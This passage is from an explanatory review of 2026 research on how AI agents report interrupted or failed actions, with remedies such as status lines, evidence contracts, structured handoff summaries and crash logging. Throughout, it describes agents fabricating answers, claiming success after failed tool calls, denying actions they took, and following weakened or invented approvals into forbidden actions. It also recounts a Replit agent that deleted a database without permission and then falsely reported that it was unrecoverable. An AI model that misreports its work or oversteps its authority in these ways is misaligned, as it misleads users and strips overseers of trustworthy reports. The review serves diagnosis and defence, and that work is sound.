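"Fabricated" here covers any wrong or unsupported answer, so it can include an ordinary slip in arithmetic.

Agents fabricated most often, in 38.3% of runs, when a tool returned only part of the data. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. When the system refused access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported failure in 78.1%.

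To check that the returned data caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a plain denial. Agents rarely questioned damaged data. When the data was partial or malformed, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in only 7.0% of runs, which is evidence against the idea that repeated failures lead agents to invent answers.

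### Claims of success

An agent can also claim success even when a tool result shows that the action failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models a user's request and a failed tool result, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program, and asked only for the reply to the user. Without special instructions, six models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of replies and invented details in 28.3%.

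The user's wording probably explains much of this. A fifth of the 100 tasks were neutral, and the rest put one of four kinds of pressure on the model: the user expected a particular answer, was in a hurry, forced a choice or wanted the failure concealed. In the first three models tested, the false success rate was 85.0% in the forced-choice tasks but close to zero in the neutral, hurried and expected-answer tasks. The average across all five groups was 28.5%, so the rate in the concealment tasks was at most about 58%. Each group used different tasks, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. Still, asking an agent a yes-or-no question such as "Did the payment go through?" after a timeout seems unwise.

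Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false success in 9,876 existing runs of a customer-service benchmark. Nobody had deliberately interrupted these agents, and most of the runs succeeded. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, the agent claimed success in its closing message in 616, admitted failure or handed over in 753, and was unclear in 361. In one type of case, an airline agent tells the customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of one.

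False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telephone-company tasks, where the simulated customer can check the agent's work. That check may discourage false claims, but Advani tested only one such setting and can't rule out other causes. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

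Advani identified these claims by searching closing messages for phrases such as "successfully". This method can also flag a true statement about one step of a task that failed at another step. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

Coding agents make similar claims about work they have only partly finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong branch, so the requested update never arrived. An agent that checks only whether its last command succeeded can miss such a failure.

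*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, found that 679 of the complaints, or 10.3%, were about agents misrepresenting what they had done. Because the study covers only complaints, it doesn't measure how often agents misreport in ordinary use.

### Why a second model often misses a false claim

A company might ask another model to read each conversation and judge whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five such judges with several prompts and measured their accuracy by *AUROC*, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification.

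The judges treated confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failure as 0.27 to 0.36 more likely when the agent's message admitted failure than when it asserted completion, whatever had happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge, and its score rose from 0.576 to 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's closing message.

A simple classifier that counts words and phrases scored about 0.83 on new tasks. If it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for a person to review, it would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags would be false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa.

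Kaynar and colleagues had a similar problem with a second model that could reject an agent's answer. In an early version, 39 of the model's 118 rejections were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. They replaced most of the model's final check with code that looks for the agent's figures in the tool outputs and recalculates totals. Together with supervision during the run, this cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The agent's $32,000 total would pass the check, because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

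### Denied actions and omitted duplicates

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, found that agents sometimes denied actions they had just taken. Four open-weight models worked as assistants in a simulated bank and had to follow its operations manual. They broke one of its rules in 287 of 3,120 episodes. In 26.1% of those 287, two model judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Explicit claims of actions the agent had not taken appeared in only 0.1% of all episodes.

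In a typical case, a customer wants to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day limit. The agent processes the withdrawal, even though the manual forbids it. When the customer then asks for an exception, the agent replies that the period has expired and it cannot process the withdrawal. Anyone who read only the conversation would conclude that the agent had correctly refused.

Denials were most common, at 41.3% of violations, in a harness where the model writes a list of actions and a message to the customer in a single reply. In several cases, the model noticed partway through the message that it had miscalculated the date, but the list already contained the withdrawal, so the harness carried it out. If the model wrote the message after the actions ran, it could at least see what it had done.

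The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because Huyut scripted the customer's second message in advance. In it, the customer asks for an exception as though the agent had refused, which may prompt the agent to agree that it had. Huyut checked the judges' labels by hand in 100 episodes and found good agreement on denials, but still treats the 26.1% figure as approximate.

Agents left duplicates out of their reports much more often in Li's Limbo sandbox. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as "completed", and in 80% it also left the report's list of uncertain operations empty.

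Many of these agents could not have known about the duplicate. Li's averages for eight of the nine models imply that about 85% of the duplicates came from requests still in flight or from double deliveries. An agent has nothing to report after a double delivery, but after a timeout it could have reported that the original attempt might still take effect.

Agents also failed to mention uncertainty when they could easily have checked what had happened. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini received a server error after sending an email, although the email had gone out. It immediately sent the email again and reported that the task was complete.

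### Why the rates differ

These studies count different faults in different groups of runs, so an average of their rates would mean nothing. The main differences are these:

| Source | Fault counted | Measured among | Could the agent see the problem? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Unusable or invented value, or a false excuse | Failed lookups | Clearly in two of eight failure types | 10–25%, by prompt |
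| Kaynar and colleagues | Wrong or unsupported answer | Runs with a planned fault | Usually, but less so with partial data | 6–26%, by agent |
| Zhu and colleagues | Unsupported claim of success | Replies after a failed tool call | Yes | 22.8% |
| Advani | Unsupported claim of success | Failed customer-service runs | Varied, as nobody planted a fault | 36% |
| Li | Report of "completed" | Runs with a duplicate | Often not | 90% |
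| Huyut | Denial of an executed action | Runs that broke a rule | The action was the agent's own | 26.1% |
| Huyut | Claim of an action not taken | All runs | Actions never failed | 0.1% |

The choice of denominator alone can greatly change the rate of false reports. Advani's 616 false successes are 36% of failed runs but 6% of all runs, because most runs succeeded. Huyut's denials likewise make up 26.1% of violations but about 2.4% of all episodes.

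The rate of false reports also depends on the task. False completion claims were rare in Huyut's bank partly because every action the agent attempted went through. An agent there could not send a payment, lose the reply and wrongly report success. Huyut's 0.1% therefore doesn't contradict the much higher rates of false success in the other studies, and it provides little evidence about how agents report interrupted actions.

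### Dishonesty or missing information?

An agent can give a false report because it misstated the relevant facts or because it never had them. Telling an agent to be honest can't help it report something it doesn't know.

The evidence that agents report falsely because they lack information is strongest when a tool returns damaged data. Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in at most 1.2% of responses after an explicit error, whatever the prompt, but much more often when it had to work out that the lookup had failed. Kaynar and colleagues tested this more directly by instructing agents to say when data was unavailable and never to invent a value. Fabrication after a refused file access fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data it went from 38% to 40%, as one would expect if the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

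But agents also misreport facts they can see. The models tested by Zhu and colleagues could see that the tool had failed but still claimed success in more than a fifth of replies. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review that its history contradicted or didn't mention the unread files.

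A model may not use a fact in its history when it writes the report. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents acted without first writing out their reasoning, although the share of correct answers stayed the same. This suggests that some false reports occur because the model doesn't examine the evidence it has. Reasoning doesn't always prevent false reports, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking's results show.

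A model may also give a false answer because the prompt seems to allow no other. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails. The 85.0% rate under forced choice also fits this explanation. Such a reply is still false, but it is weak evidence that the model would make the same claim if the user simply asked what happened.

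None of these experiments shows that agents intended to deceive. Missing information explains much of the fabrication from damaged data and many of the duplicates that agents left out of their reports. It doesn't explain claims that contradict a visible error or the agent's own record. A stricter reporting format is more likely to help with those claims.

The explanations can be hard to tell apart, as a case from July 2025 shows. An agent from the coding-tools company Replit deleted, without permission, a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin said the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He later wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

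Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the tool had backups that users could restore with one click, according to NDTV. A Replit spokesperson told the technology news site IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*). Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation.

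That remedy makes sense if the agent lacked information about rollbacks. But an agent that doesn't know whether a rollback is possible can say so, and this one also claimed to have destroyed backups that still existed. The case is only a partial parallel, because the agent had not lost the result of an interrupted action. It still shows why a false report can be dangerous during recovery. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

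### Asking for a status and evidence

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% by adding a short instruction to the prompt. The instruction listed the kinds of result that count as a failed retrieval and required the model to write a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Two other instructions, which told the model to check the result but didn't require the status line, reduced the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%.

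Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. This is plausible, but their instruction also told the model that empty, redacted and unreadable results are failures, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that list. The instruction also worked less well in the three frameworks, where 3.6% to 6.1% of responses were still dishonest.

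Software can use the status line too. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of its response was honest more than 99% of the time, but when it left out the line, it fabricated in nearly half of cases. A harness could therefore hold back any response without the line.

Zhu and colleagues compared a general instruction to be open about failures with an *evidence contract*, which requires the model to fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The results for all six models were:

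| Outcome | No special instruction | General instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The general instruction cut false success from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the contract, no model exceeded 2.0%. The contract changed the wording, rules and format together, so it is unclear which mattered most. The scorers could also often recognise the contract by its four fields.

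These two experiments also tested both remedies only on tool calls that failed, so a model that always reported failure would never make a false claim of success. Before relying on either format, a company would need to check that its agents still report successful actions as successful.

An interrupted payment also needs a status besides "OK" and "FAILED", because either could be false if the 1,200-dollar renewal times out. "Unknown" would be accurate, with the timeout as the evidence and a possible charge as the limitation. The next action would be to check the customer's charges before anyone sends a new request. Limbo gave agents a place to report this kind of uncertainty, but they seldom used it after causing a duplicate, so the harness may have to fill in "unknown" itself whenever a payment ends without a confirmed result.

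## What does a handoff summary preserve, and what does it lose?

A *handoff summary* explains how to continue the work, whereas a final report explains to the user how it ended. The summary's reader is another agent, or the same agent in a later session, and may have no other record of the work.

Models write many of these summaries during compaction, when the harness requests them. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) includes the instruction it uses, which pauses the task and calls for a summary "for another agent that will resume the original task", covering progress, key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and critical data. The harness then keeps only the original task, the summary and the latest action with its result. If the 1,200-dollar renewal timed out two steps earlier, its idempotency key survives only if the model copied it into the summary. The instruction doesn't specifically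 require the summary to list approvals or actions whose outcomes are unknown.

A harness may also need a summary when it changes models or sessions, for example when a cheaper model passes a difficult task to a stronger one. Agents can also write a summary unasked when they stop, but there is less evidence on this. In held-out tests in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), 70% to 84% of compactions came when the agent tried to finish, but the harness intercepted the attempt and told the agent to write the summary. ImpasseBench agents chose when to send a ticket, though their instructions told them to use tickets for persistent problems. Neither result shows how often an agent would write a useful note unasked.

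### What survives compaction

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent continue tasks from a summary to measure how much the summary had lost. They took 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs and cut each one off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent carried on from the summary. It succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, and in 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

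Not all of this loss is due to the summaries. An agent that has solved a task three times might still fail the fourth. The agent also had only as many actions left as the original successful run had needed, so repeating any work could exhaust the budget. Running out of actions this way was a common failure when the summary left information out. When the summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent tended to stop too early.

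Summaries mattered most when the progress existed only in the history. In web research, success fell from 52.9% after an early cut to 34.6% after a late one, because the summary had to hold more of the evidence. In coding, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because the edited files remained. After a late cut, the coding agent succeeded 71.9% of the time with the edited files and no summary.

In the renewal case, if the card was charged, the payment service has a record of it even if the summary omits it. But the key and the manager's exact words may exist only in the history.

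Jiang and colleagues train a model to write better summaries by comparing what it does with the summary to what it would have done with the full history:

D(m) = E[Σ KL(π(· | short, s) ‖ π(· | full, s))]

Here *m* is the summary, *s* is the text since compaction, and π gives the model's probabilities for the next token in the shortened or full context. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The sum covers every token of the agent's later actions, and training rewards summaries with a low D. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 4.6 percentage points higher in web research and 4.3 points higher in software repair with this training than with training on task success alone.

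The method scores a summary by comparing what an agent does after reading it with what an agent with the full history would do. If the agent with the full history would have wrongly sent a second payment, a summary that leads to the same mistake gets a good score.

### The cost of taking over

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied what happens when a second agent takes over a half-finished software repair. *Handoff debt* is their term for the extra work it must do to rediscover what the first agent already knew. They interrupted a Qwen agent in 75 repairs at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. This produced 181 handoffs. The second agent always received the files and the original task, in one of four formats:

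- *Repository only*: nothing else.
- *Raw trace*: the first agent's full log of actions and results. The opening prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note.
- *Summary notes*: a free-form account written by a model.
- *Structured notes*: a form with fixed fields. Code filled in facts such as the changed files and the latest test command, and a model filled in the rest, including remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action.

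The prompts told the second agent to treat any notes as history to verify, not as established truth. The table shows the share of repairs solved and the median number of events (model actions and tool outputs).

| Second agent | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
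| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Every form of history reduced the second agent's work, although these counts leave out the work of writing the notes. The raw trace improved success for all three models, but the notes clearly did so only for Devstral, and the small gains for Qwen and Gemma could be chance.

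In 61 of the handoffs, the first agent had already fixed the problem, so the second only had to avoid breaking the fix. Devstral left the fix working in 77.0% of these cases when it had only the files, and in 93.4% to 98.4% when it also had some history. These cases are the study's closest match to the renewal, where the next agent also has to recognise that something may already be done.

Notes sometimes made the second agent worse. With summary notes, Gemma solved 13 repairs that it had failed with the files alone, but failed ten that it had solved without notes. Each condition ran once, so some of these reversals would have happened anyway. In the 110 handoffs where work remained, Gemma solved 17.3% without notes, 15.5% with summary notes and 16.4% with structured notes, a difference of one or two repairs.

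In individual failures, KC and Budathoki found notes that left out an exact test command or a warning, and agents that trusted the first agent's mistaken interpretation instead of rechecking it. Even a note with a fixed format can fail to convey a crucial fact. In one repair of the testing tool pytest, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed. The agent given that note failed, while the agents given the free-form summary or the raw trace succeeded.

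### When a condition becomes a caveat

A summary can mention every relevant fact and still change what the next agent thinks it may do. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company wants to send a document to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewer finds that sending it requires a security approval, which is missing. The handoff summary describes the approval as "a formality" to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

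In the experiment, a model with the full record identified the condition that blocked the action, a second call wrote the handoff, and a third call chose what to do. The third call saw the handoff and the task but not the full policy. The researchers varied how the handoff was produced and kept the permissions the same. In all 1,296 main episodes, the first model correctly identified the block, so the failures below arose in later stages.

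| How the handoff treated the condition | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
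| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

These percentages do not show how often summaries weaken conditions in ordinary use, because the researchers set up the pressures that weakened them. The researchers also told the last model that a caveat does not block an action, so the rates of forbidden action partly measure how well it followed that instruction.

The instruction to stop mattered most in an experiment on repairing handoffs. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and added four facts: that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it and what the agent may do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When the researchers left out only the stop instruction, 7.0% of runs chose the forbidden action. No runs did when they left out any one of the other facts instead. In a separate test, adding only the stop instruction reduced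 forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition reduced them to 73.4%.

This suggests that recording the renewal's outcome as "unknown" may not be enough. The summary should also include an instruction not to make a new charge until someone has found out whether the earlier charge went through.

Telling the last model to check for authorisation also cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But it didn't change the handoff, so the next agent to read it would need the same instruction.

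### Rules and approvals that nobody gave

Summaries can also add permissions and restrictions. Chu looked for these in synthetic office and coding tasks with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. After compaction, the next instance of the agent saw the summary but not the user's original request. Two AI readers, both copies of Claude Opus 5.5, compared suspicious sentences with the ledger. On new instances of the held-out tasks, they confirmed the following:

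| Model that wrote the summary | Unsupported restriction | Unsupported approval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13 of 1,044 (1.2%) | 1 of 1,044 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26 of 1,094 (2.4%) | 14 of 1,094 (1.3%) |

The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a set of rules had flagged. Their labels are also uncertain. A human author who checked 60 items from an earlier run agreed with the AI readers on 78% and found more unsupported claims than they did.

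In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, and the next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. Other false approvals came from a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything.

To test whether such sentences change what the agent does, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and ran the next agent several times, both with the original summary and with the unsupported sentences replaced by bland filler. In two sets of runs combined, replacing false approvals reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. Agents with the full history took no unauthorised actions. Chu decided to combine the sets after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, which could be chance.

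Replacing false restrictions with the filler had a much smaller effect. In the test planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler. Most of these restrictions had followed a rejected request that named the wrong target, such as the wrong document, so removing the restriction still left the agent without the right target. When the summary stated the true permission, including the target, agents asked for confirmation in 43 runs.

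A vague system prompt seems to make invented restrictions more common in handoff summaries. Chu replaced "Some actions need approval" with a sentence saying that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. The share of held-out summaries with a confirmed false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. The new sentence was safe in these tasks because the rules or the request named every required approval. In a company with unwritten approval rules, the same sentence could stop an agent from asking for approval when it should.

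Chu's main results come from small open-weight models, but other models may have the same problem. According to Chu, OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries during training and 0.27% of another's.

### Finishing only what remains

An agent that takes over a task halfway must neither start again nor assume everything is done. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call this *residual completion* in *Do Not Restart*. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model pays invoice INV-42, which the user has confirmed, and then hands over. The second model must still send the receipt, without paying again or switching to another invoice.

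Their method has three steps:

1. Before the second model proposes anything, the system draws up a contract from the request, the history and the receipts returned by tools. The contract lists the choices and effects to preserve and the work that remains. The second model cannot change it.
2. The second model proposes all its remaining actions at once, working on a copy of the environment where possible. Each action is linked to the task it completes and the information it needs.
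3. The system compares the whole plan with the contract before it allows any change to the real environment. It then carries out the plan and accepts the work as complete only if real receipts confirm every remaining task.

Checking the whole plan matters because a filter that checks each action separately can block a second payment but can't detect a missing step, such as sending the receipt.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five tool-use benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 mini starting each task and GPT-5.5 taking over where needed. The pair succeeded in 70.8% of tasks on average, at about a third of the cost of GPT-5.5 working alone, which succeeded in 69.6%. When GPT-5.5 took over from the same points without the contract, complete plan or checks, the success rate was 58.9%. Adding the contract raised it to 62.1%, then adding the complete plan to 65.4%, and finally adding the checks to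 70.8%.

In an audit, however, the contract missed six of the 68 lasting changes that the agent still had to make. Later checks blocked four of these omissions, but the other two ended in false reports of success. Deng and colleagues measured task success and cost but not how often agents repeated a payment, so the results don't show how many duplicate charges the method prevents.

A more basic gap is that the contract protects only effects that have a receipt, and the timed-out renewal payment has none. If the system treats everything without a receipt as unfinished, it will list the charge as remaining work, and the second model may pay again. The contract would need a third category for actions that may already have happened.

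### When a clean history hides an error

A harness could also tidy the history before passing it on, so that old mistakes don't distract the next agent. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the tidied history no longer matches the world. The researchers rewrote a wrong action as though the agent had done the right thing, rather than simply deleting failed steps.

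In the first experiment, the researchers paused 319 tasks in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from different versions of the history, with the wrong value always left in the grid. When the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value, the models got 44% of the next few values right, compared with 50% when the history showed the error. A note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an equally long note with no useful content.

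Both versions contained the correct value, so the information alone was not enough. The false history made it look as if nothing was left to fix. The note also arrived as a user message and described the grid as still wrong, so its advantage may not come from truthfulness alone.

The second experiment is closer to a lost or misleading reply. An agent had just changed a database, and the researchers varied both whether the change was really there and whether the history showed success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks that the same two models completed:

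| State of the database | History shows success | History shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| The change is there | 49% | 38% |

The models did better when the history was true, whether it recorded a success or a failure. Six of the eight models clearly showed this effect. In the renewal example, a summary would hurt performance if it recorded "renewed" when the request never ran, or "failed" when the charge went through. Pakhomov and colleagues did not test a history that marked the result as unknown.

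### The renewal in two summaries

Suppose a manager named Dana Ortiz approves the 1,200-dollar renewal. The agent sends the request, receives a timeout and finds nothing in the list of charges. The harness then compacts the conversation, and the agent writes:

> I renewed sub_99 for $1,200 after a brief network problem. Renewals are approved. You could double-check the charge if there is time. The receipt still has to go to the customer.

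The first sentence reports an unknown outcome as a success. The second extends approval for one renewal to any renewal. The third makes a necessary check optional. The key is missing altogether.

If the original request never ran, the next agent may email the customer about a payment that was never made while the subscription lapses. If the agent instead checks and finds no charge, it may take "renewals are approved" as permission to send the payment again under a new key. If the first request then goes through late, the customer is charged twice, for a total of $2,400.

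A good summary keeps what the agent knows apart from what it doesn't:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sent | One `process_renewal` request: sub_99, $1,200, memo "October renewal" |
| When | 7 October, 14:02:10 UTC; timed out at 14:02:40 |
| Key | `renew-sub_99-oct`. The service's documentation guarantees one charge per key, even while a request is pending, and keeps keys for 24 hours |
| Checked | List of charges at 14:03:30: no charge found. The list can be two minutes behind |
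| Unknown | Whether the card has been charged or still will be |
| Approval | Dana Ortiz, 13:58 UTC: "Yes, renew sub_99 for $1,200 today." No other approval received |
| Stop | Do not send this charge under a new key or without a key. Only the billing team can lift this, after confirming that the first request made no charge and cannot make one later |
| Next | Today, before the key expires: repeat the identical request with the same key. Otherwise: ask billing what happened, and ask Ortiz before sending any new charge |
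| Still to do | Send the receipt, but only after the payment is confirmed |

An agent that resumes at 14:10 can safely repeat the request with the original key, provided the service works as documented. If the agent resumes the following afternoon, the key has expired and Ortiz's approval for "today" no longer applies. In that case, the summary's instruction is to ask instead of charging the card.

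The exact request matters because the service may reject a repeat with a different memo. The times matter because the agent checked the list only 50 seconds after the timeout, so the empty list proves little. Quoting Ortiz exactly makes it clear that the approval covers only one subscription, one amount and one day.

A form like this makes omissions easier to spot, but a model can still fill it in wrongly. Chu tried a compaction prompt with a heading for approvals and the exact answers received, and some summaries still contained false restrictions and approvals. It would be safer for code to copy the request, times, key and approval from the harness's records, much as KC and Budathoki had code fill in the changed files and test results. The model would then only have to describe what remains uncertain and what to do next.

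## What can the logs establish after an interruption?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an agent that decides at step 17 of a run to open a support ticket. The harness records the call as dispatched, and the ticket service creates ticket 8421. The process running the agent then dies before saving the result. After a restart, the transcript may contain the call without a result, or it may not contain the call.

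The dispatch entry shows that the agent chose to open a ticket and that the harness sent the request. Only the ticket service can confirm that ticket 8421 exists and that this request created it. Until someone checks with the service, the outcome is as unknown as it would be after a timeout.

Even a "dispatched" entry can mean either that the harness was about to send the request or that it had already sent it. If the harness writes the entry before sending, a crash in between leaves an entry for a request that never went out. If it writes the entry afterwards, a crash can leave a ticket with no log entry. Writing the entry first is safer because an investigator then at least knows which service to check.

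To test recovery, Jarmak recommends killing the process on purpose at five points. If the harness saves each event as it happens, the five points leave these logs:

| When the process dies | What the log contains | Does the ticket exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness sends the request | No dispatch | No |
| After sending, before the service acts | Dispatch | Not yet, and perhaps never |
| After the service acts, before its reply arrives | Dispatch | Yes |
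| After the reply arrives, before the harness saves the result | Dispatch and acknowledgement | Yes |
| After the harness saves the result | Dispatch, acknowledgement and result | Yes |

The log is the same whether the process dies just before or just after the service creates the ticket, so nobody can tell from the log whether the ticket exists. Real logs are often less reliable than this, because entries waiting in memory are lost when the process dies, and if the clocks of the harness and the service disagree, the ticket can appear to predate the request. Jarmak argues for saving dispatch, acknowledgement and result as separate events instead of relying on a transcript, but cites no controlled study that compares the two.

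### Four misreadings

When a call has no result, many harnesses insert one. OpenClaw and Cloudflare's Think both insert an error, which a later reader may mistake for the ticket service's answer. Joshi's harness, Crewroom, sends the text "outcome unknown" after a crash, which would be accurate for ticket 8421. But Crewroom sends the same text for a call that never started, so "unknown" can appear even when the action definitely didn't happen.

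A stand-in can also be false. Crewroom, for example, reported a stopped command as aborted when it was still running, and Joshi saw the same thing after a timeout. A genuine result can also mislead if the harness attaches it to the wrong call. Suppose an agent opens a ticket and emails a customer at the same time, and the email finishes first. A harness that matches results to calls by their order will treat the email's result as the ticket's and mark the ticket as created. Joshi's rule is that every call has exactly one result, matched by the call's identifier. However, a model that rewrites a broken reply may reuse an identifier, which then has two results.

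Joshi sorts the ways in which a call can end into 13 classes. The table groups them by whether the action could have taken effect:

| How the call ended | Could it have taken effect? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Yes | The tool |
| Failed with an error | Yes, at least in part | The tool |
| Malformed call | No | The harness, after a mistake by the model |
| Refused by a limit, an extension, the current mode, a built-in guard or a permission decision | No | The harness or a person |
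| Approval request closed unanswered | No | A stop, or someone closing the chat |
| Interrupted | Yes, if it had started | A stop, or a tool that aborted |
| Discarded because the harness is retrying the model's reply | Yes, if it had started early | The harness |
| Reply lost before the call started | No | A broken reply, a safety check or a spending cap |
| Unknown after a crash | Yes | The crash |

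None of these endings records a model's decision not to make a call, because there is then no call to log. If the harness refused a second payment, the log shows that the model tried to pay twice.

Readers can also mistake an automatic retry for the model's choice. If the service has two tickets, the model may have asked for only one, because a client library may have resent the call, as in Li's experiments. Harnesses can undercount such retries. When Joshi simulated an overloaded model provider, Crewroom sent 18 requests in six bursts of three, but its display never went past "2 of 3" and its log recorded three attempts. These were only requests for a model reply, so they could not have opened any tickets, but retries by a tool client with the same flaw could.

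If the model's reply breaks off, the harness may discard it and request a new one. A command from the discarded reply can keep running under an identifier that the model never saw, while the new reply contains the same command. The command has then been written twice, even though the model wasn't retrying it. Joshi proposes letting only calls that read data start before a reply is complete, and stopping any that are still running when the harness discards the reply.

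A run can look as if the model ended it early out of caution when something else stopped it. Joshi counted how turns ended in the logs of one person's use of Crewroom over about three weeks. In those logs, 320 turns were completed, the person stopped 40, three reached the step limit and a guard against loops ended one. The counts are incomplete, but none of those 44 early endings was the model's choice. Joshi therefore requires exactly one recorded reason for the end of every turn. Crewroom doesn't always meet this standard. When a connection closed without the usual finishing marker, it stored the broken reply as complete.

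An agent's closing message is weak evidence that the work is complete. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs across four models, one of which submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks. An agent's progress notes are also weak evidence, because the model writes them from a history that may already be wrong. Jarmak recommends accepting only evidence from the system where the action takes effect, such as the ticket number in the service's reply or a separate check of the ticket list.

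The final status can even make a run that repeated an action look better than one that didn't. In a demonstration, Jarmak killed two versions of a program after each had asked for a code change to be merged. After restarting, the simple version asked for the merge again and reported success. The guarded version asked only once, alerted a person and marked the run as failed.

### Matching the transcript with other logs

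In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what the AI agent OpenClaw leaves on a computer's disk. They ran the agent in a virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each action and compared successive images. OpenClaw's transcript links each tool call to its result by a shared identifier and records the time and any error. OpenClaw keeps a separate log of when each tool started and ended, with call and run identifiers that an investigator can use to match the log to the transcript.

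For the support ticket, this comparison could narrow down when the process died. If the log shows a start but no end, the process probably died during the call. If the log shows both but the transcript has no result, the tool returned a result and the harness lost it. If the transcript shows an error but the log has no matching end, the error may be a placeholder for the missing result.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest that a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. After an interruption, the call may instead be missing because the process crashed before saving it or because the harness discarded the reply that contained it.

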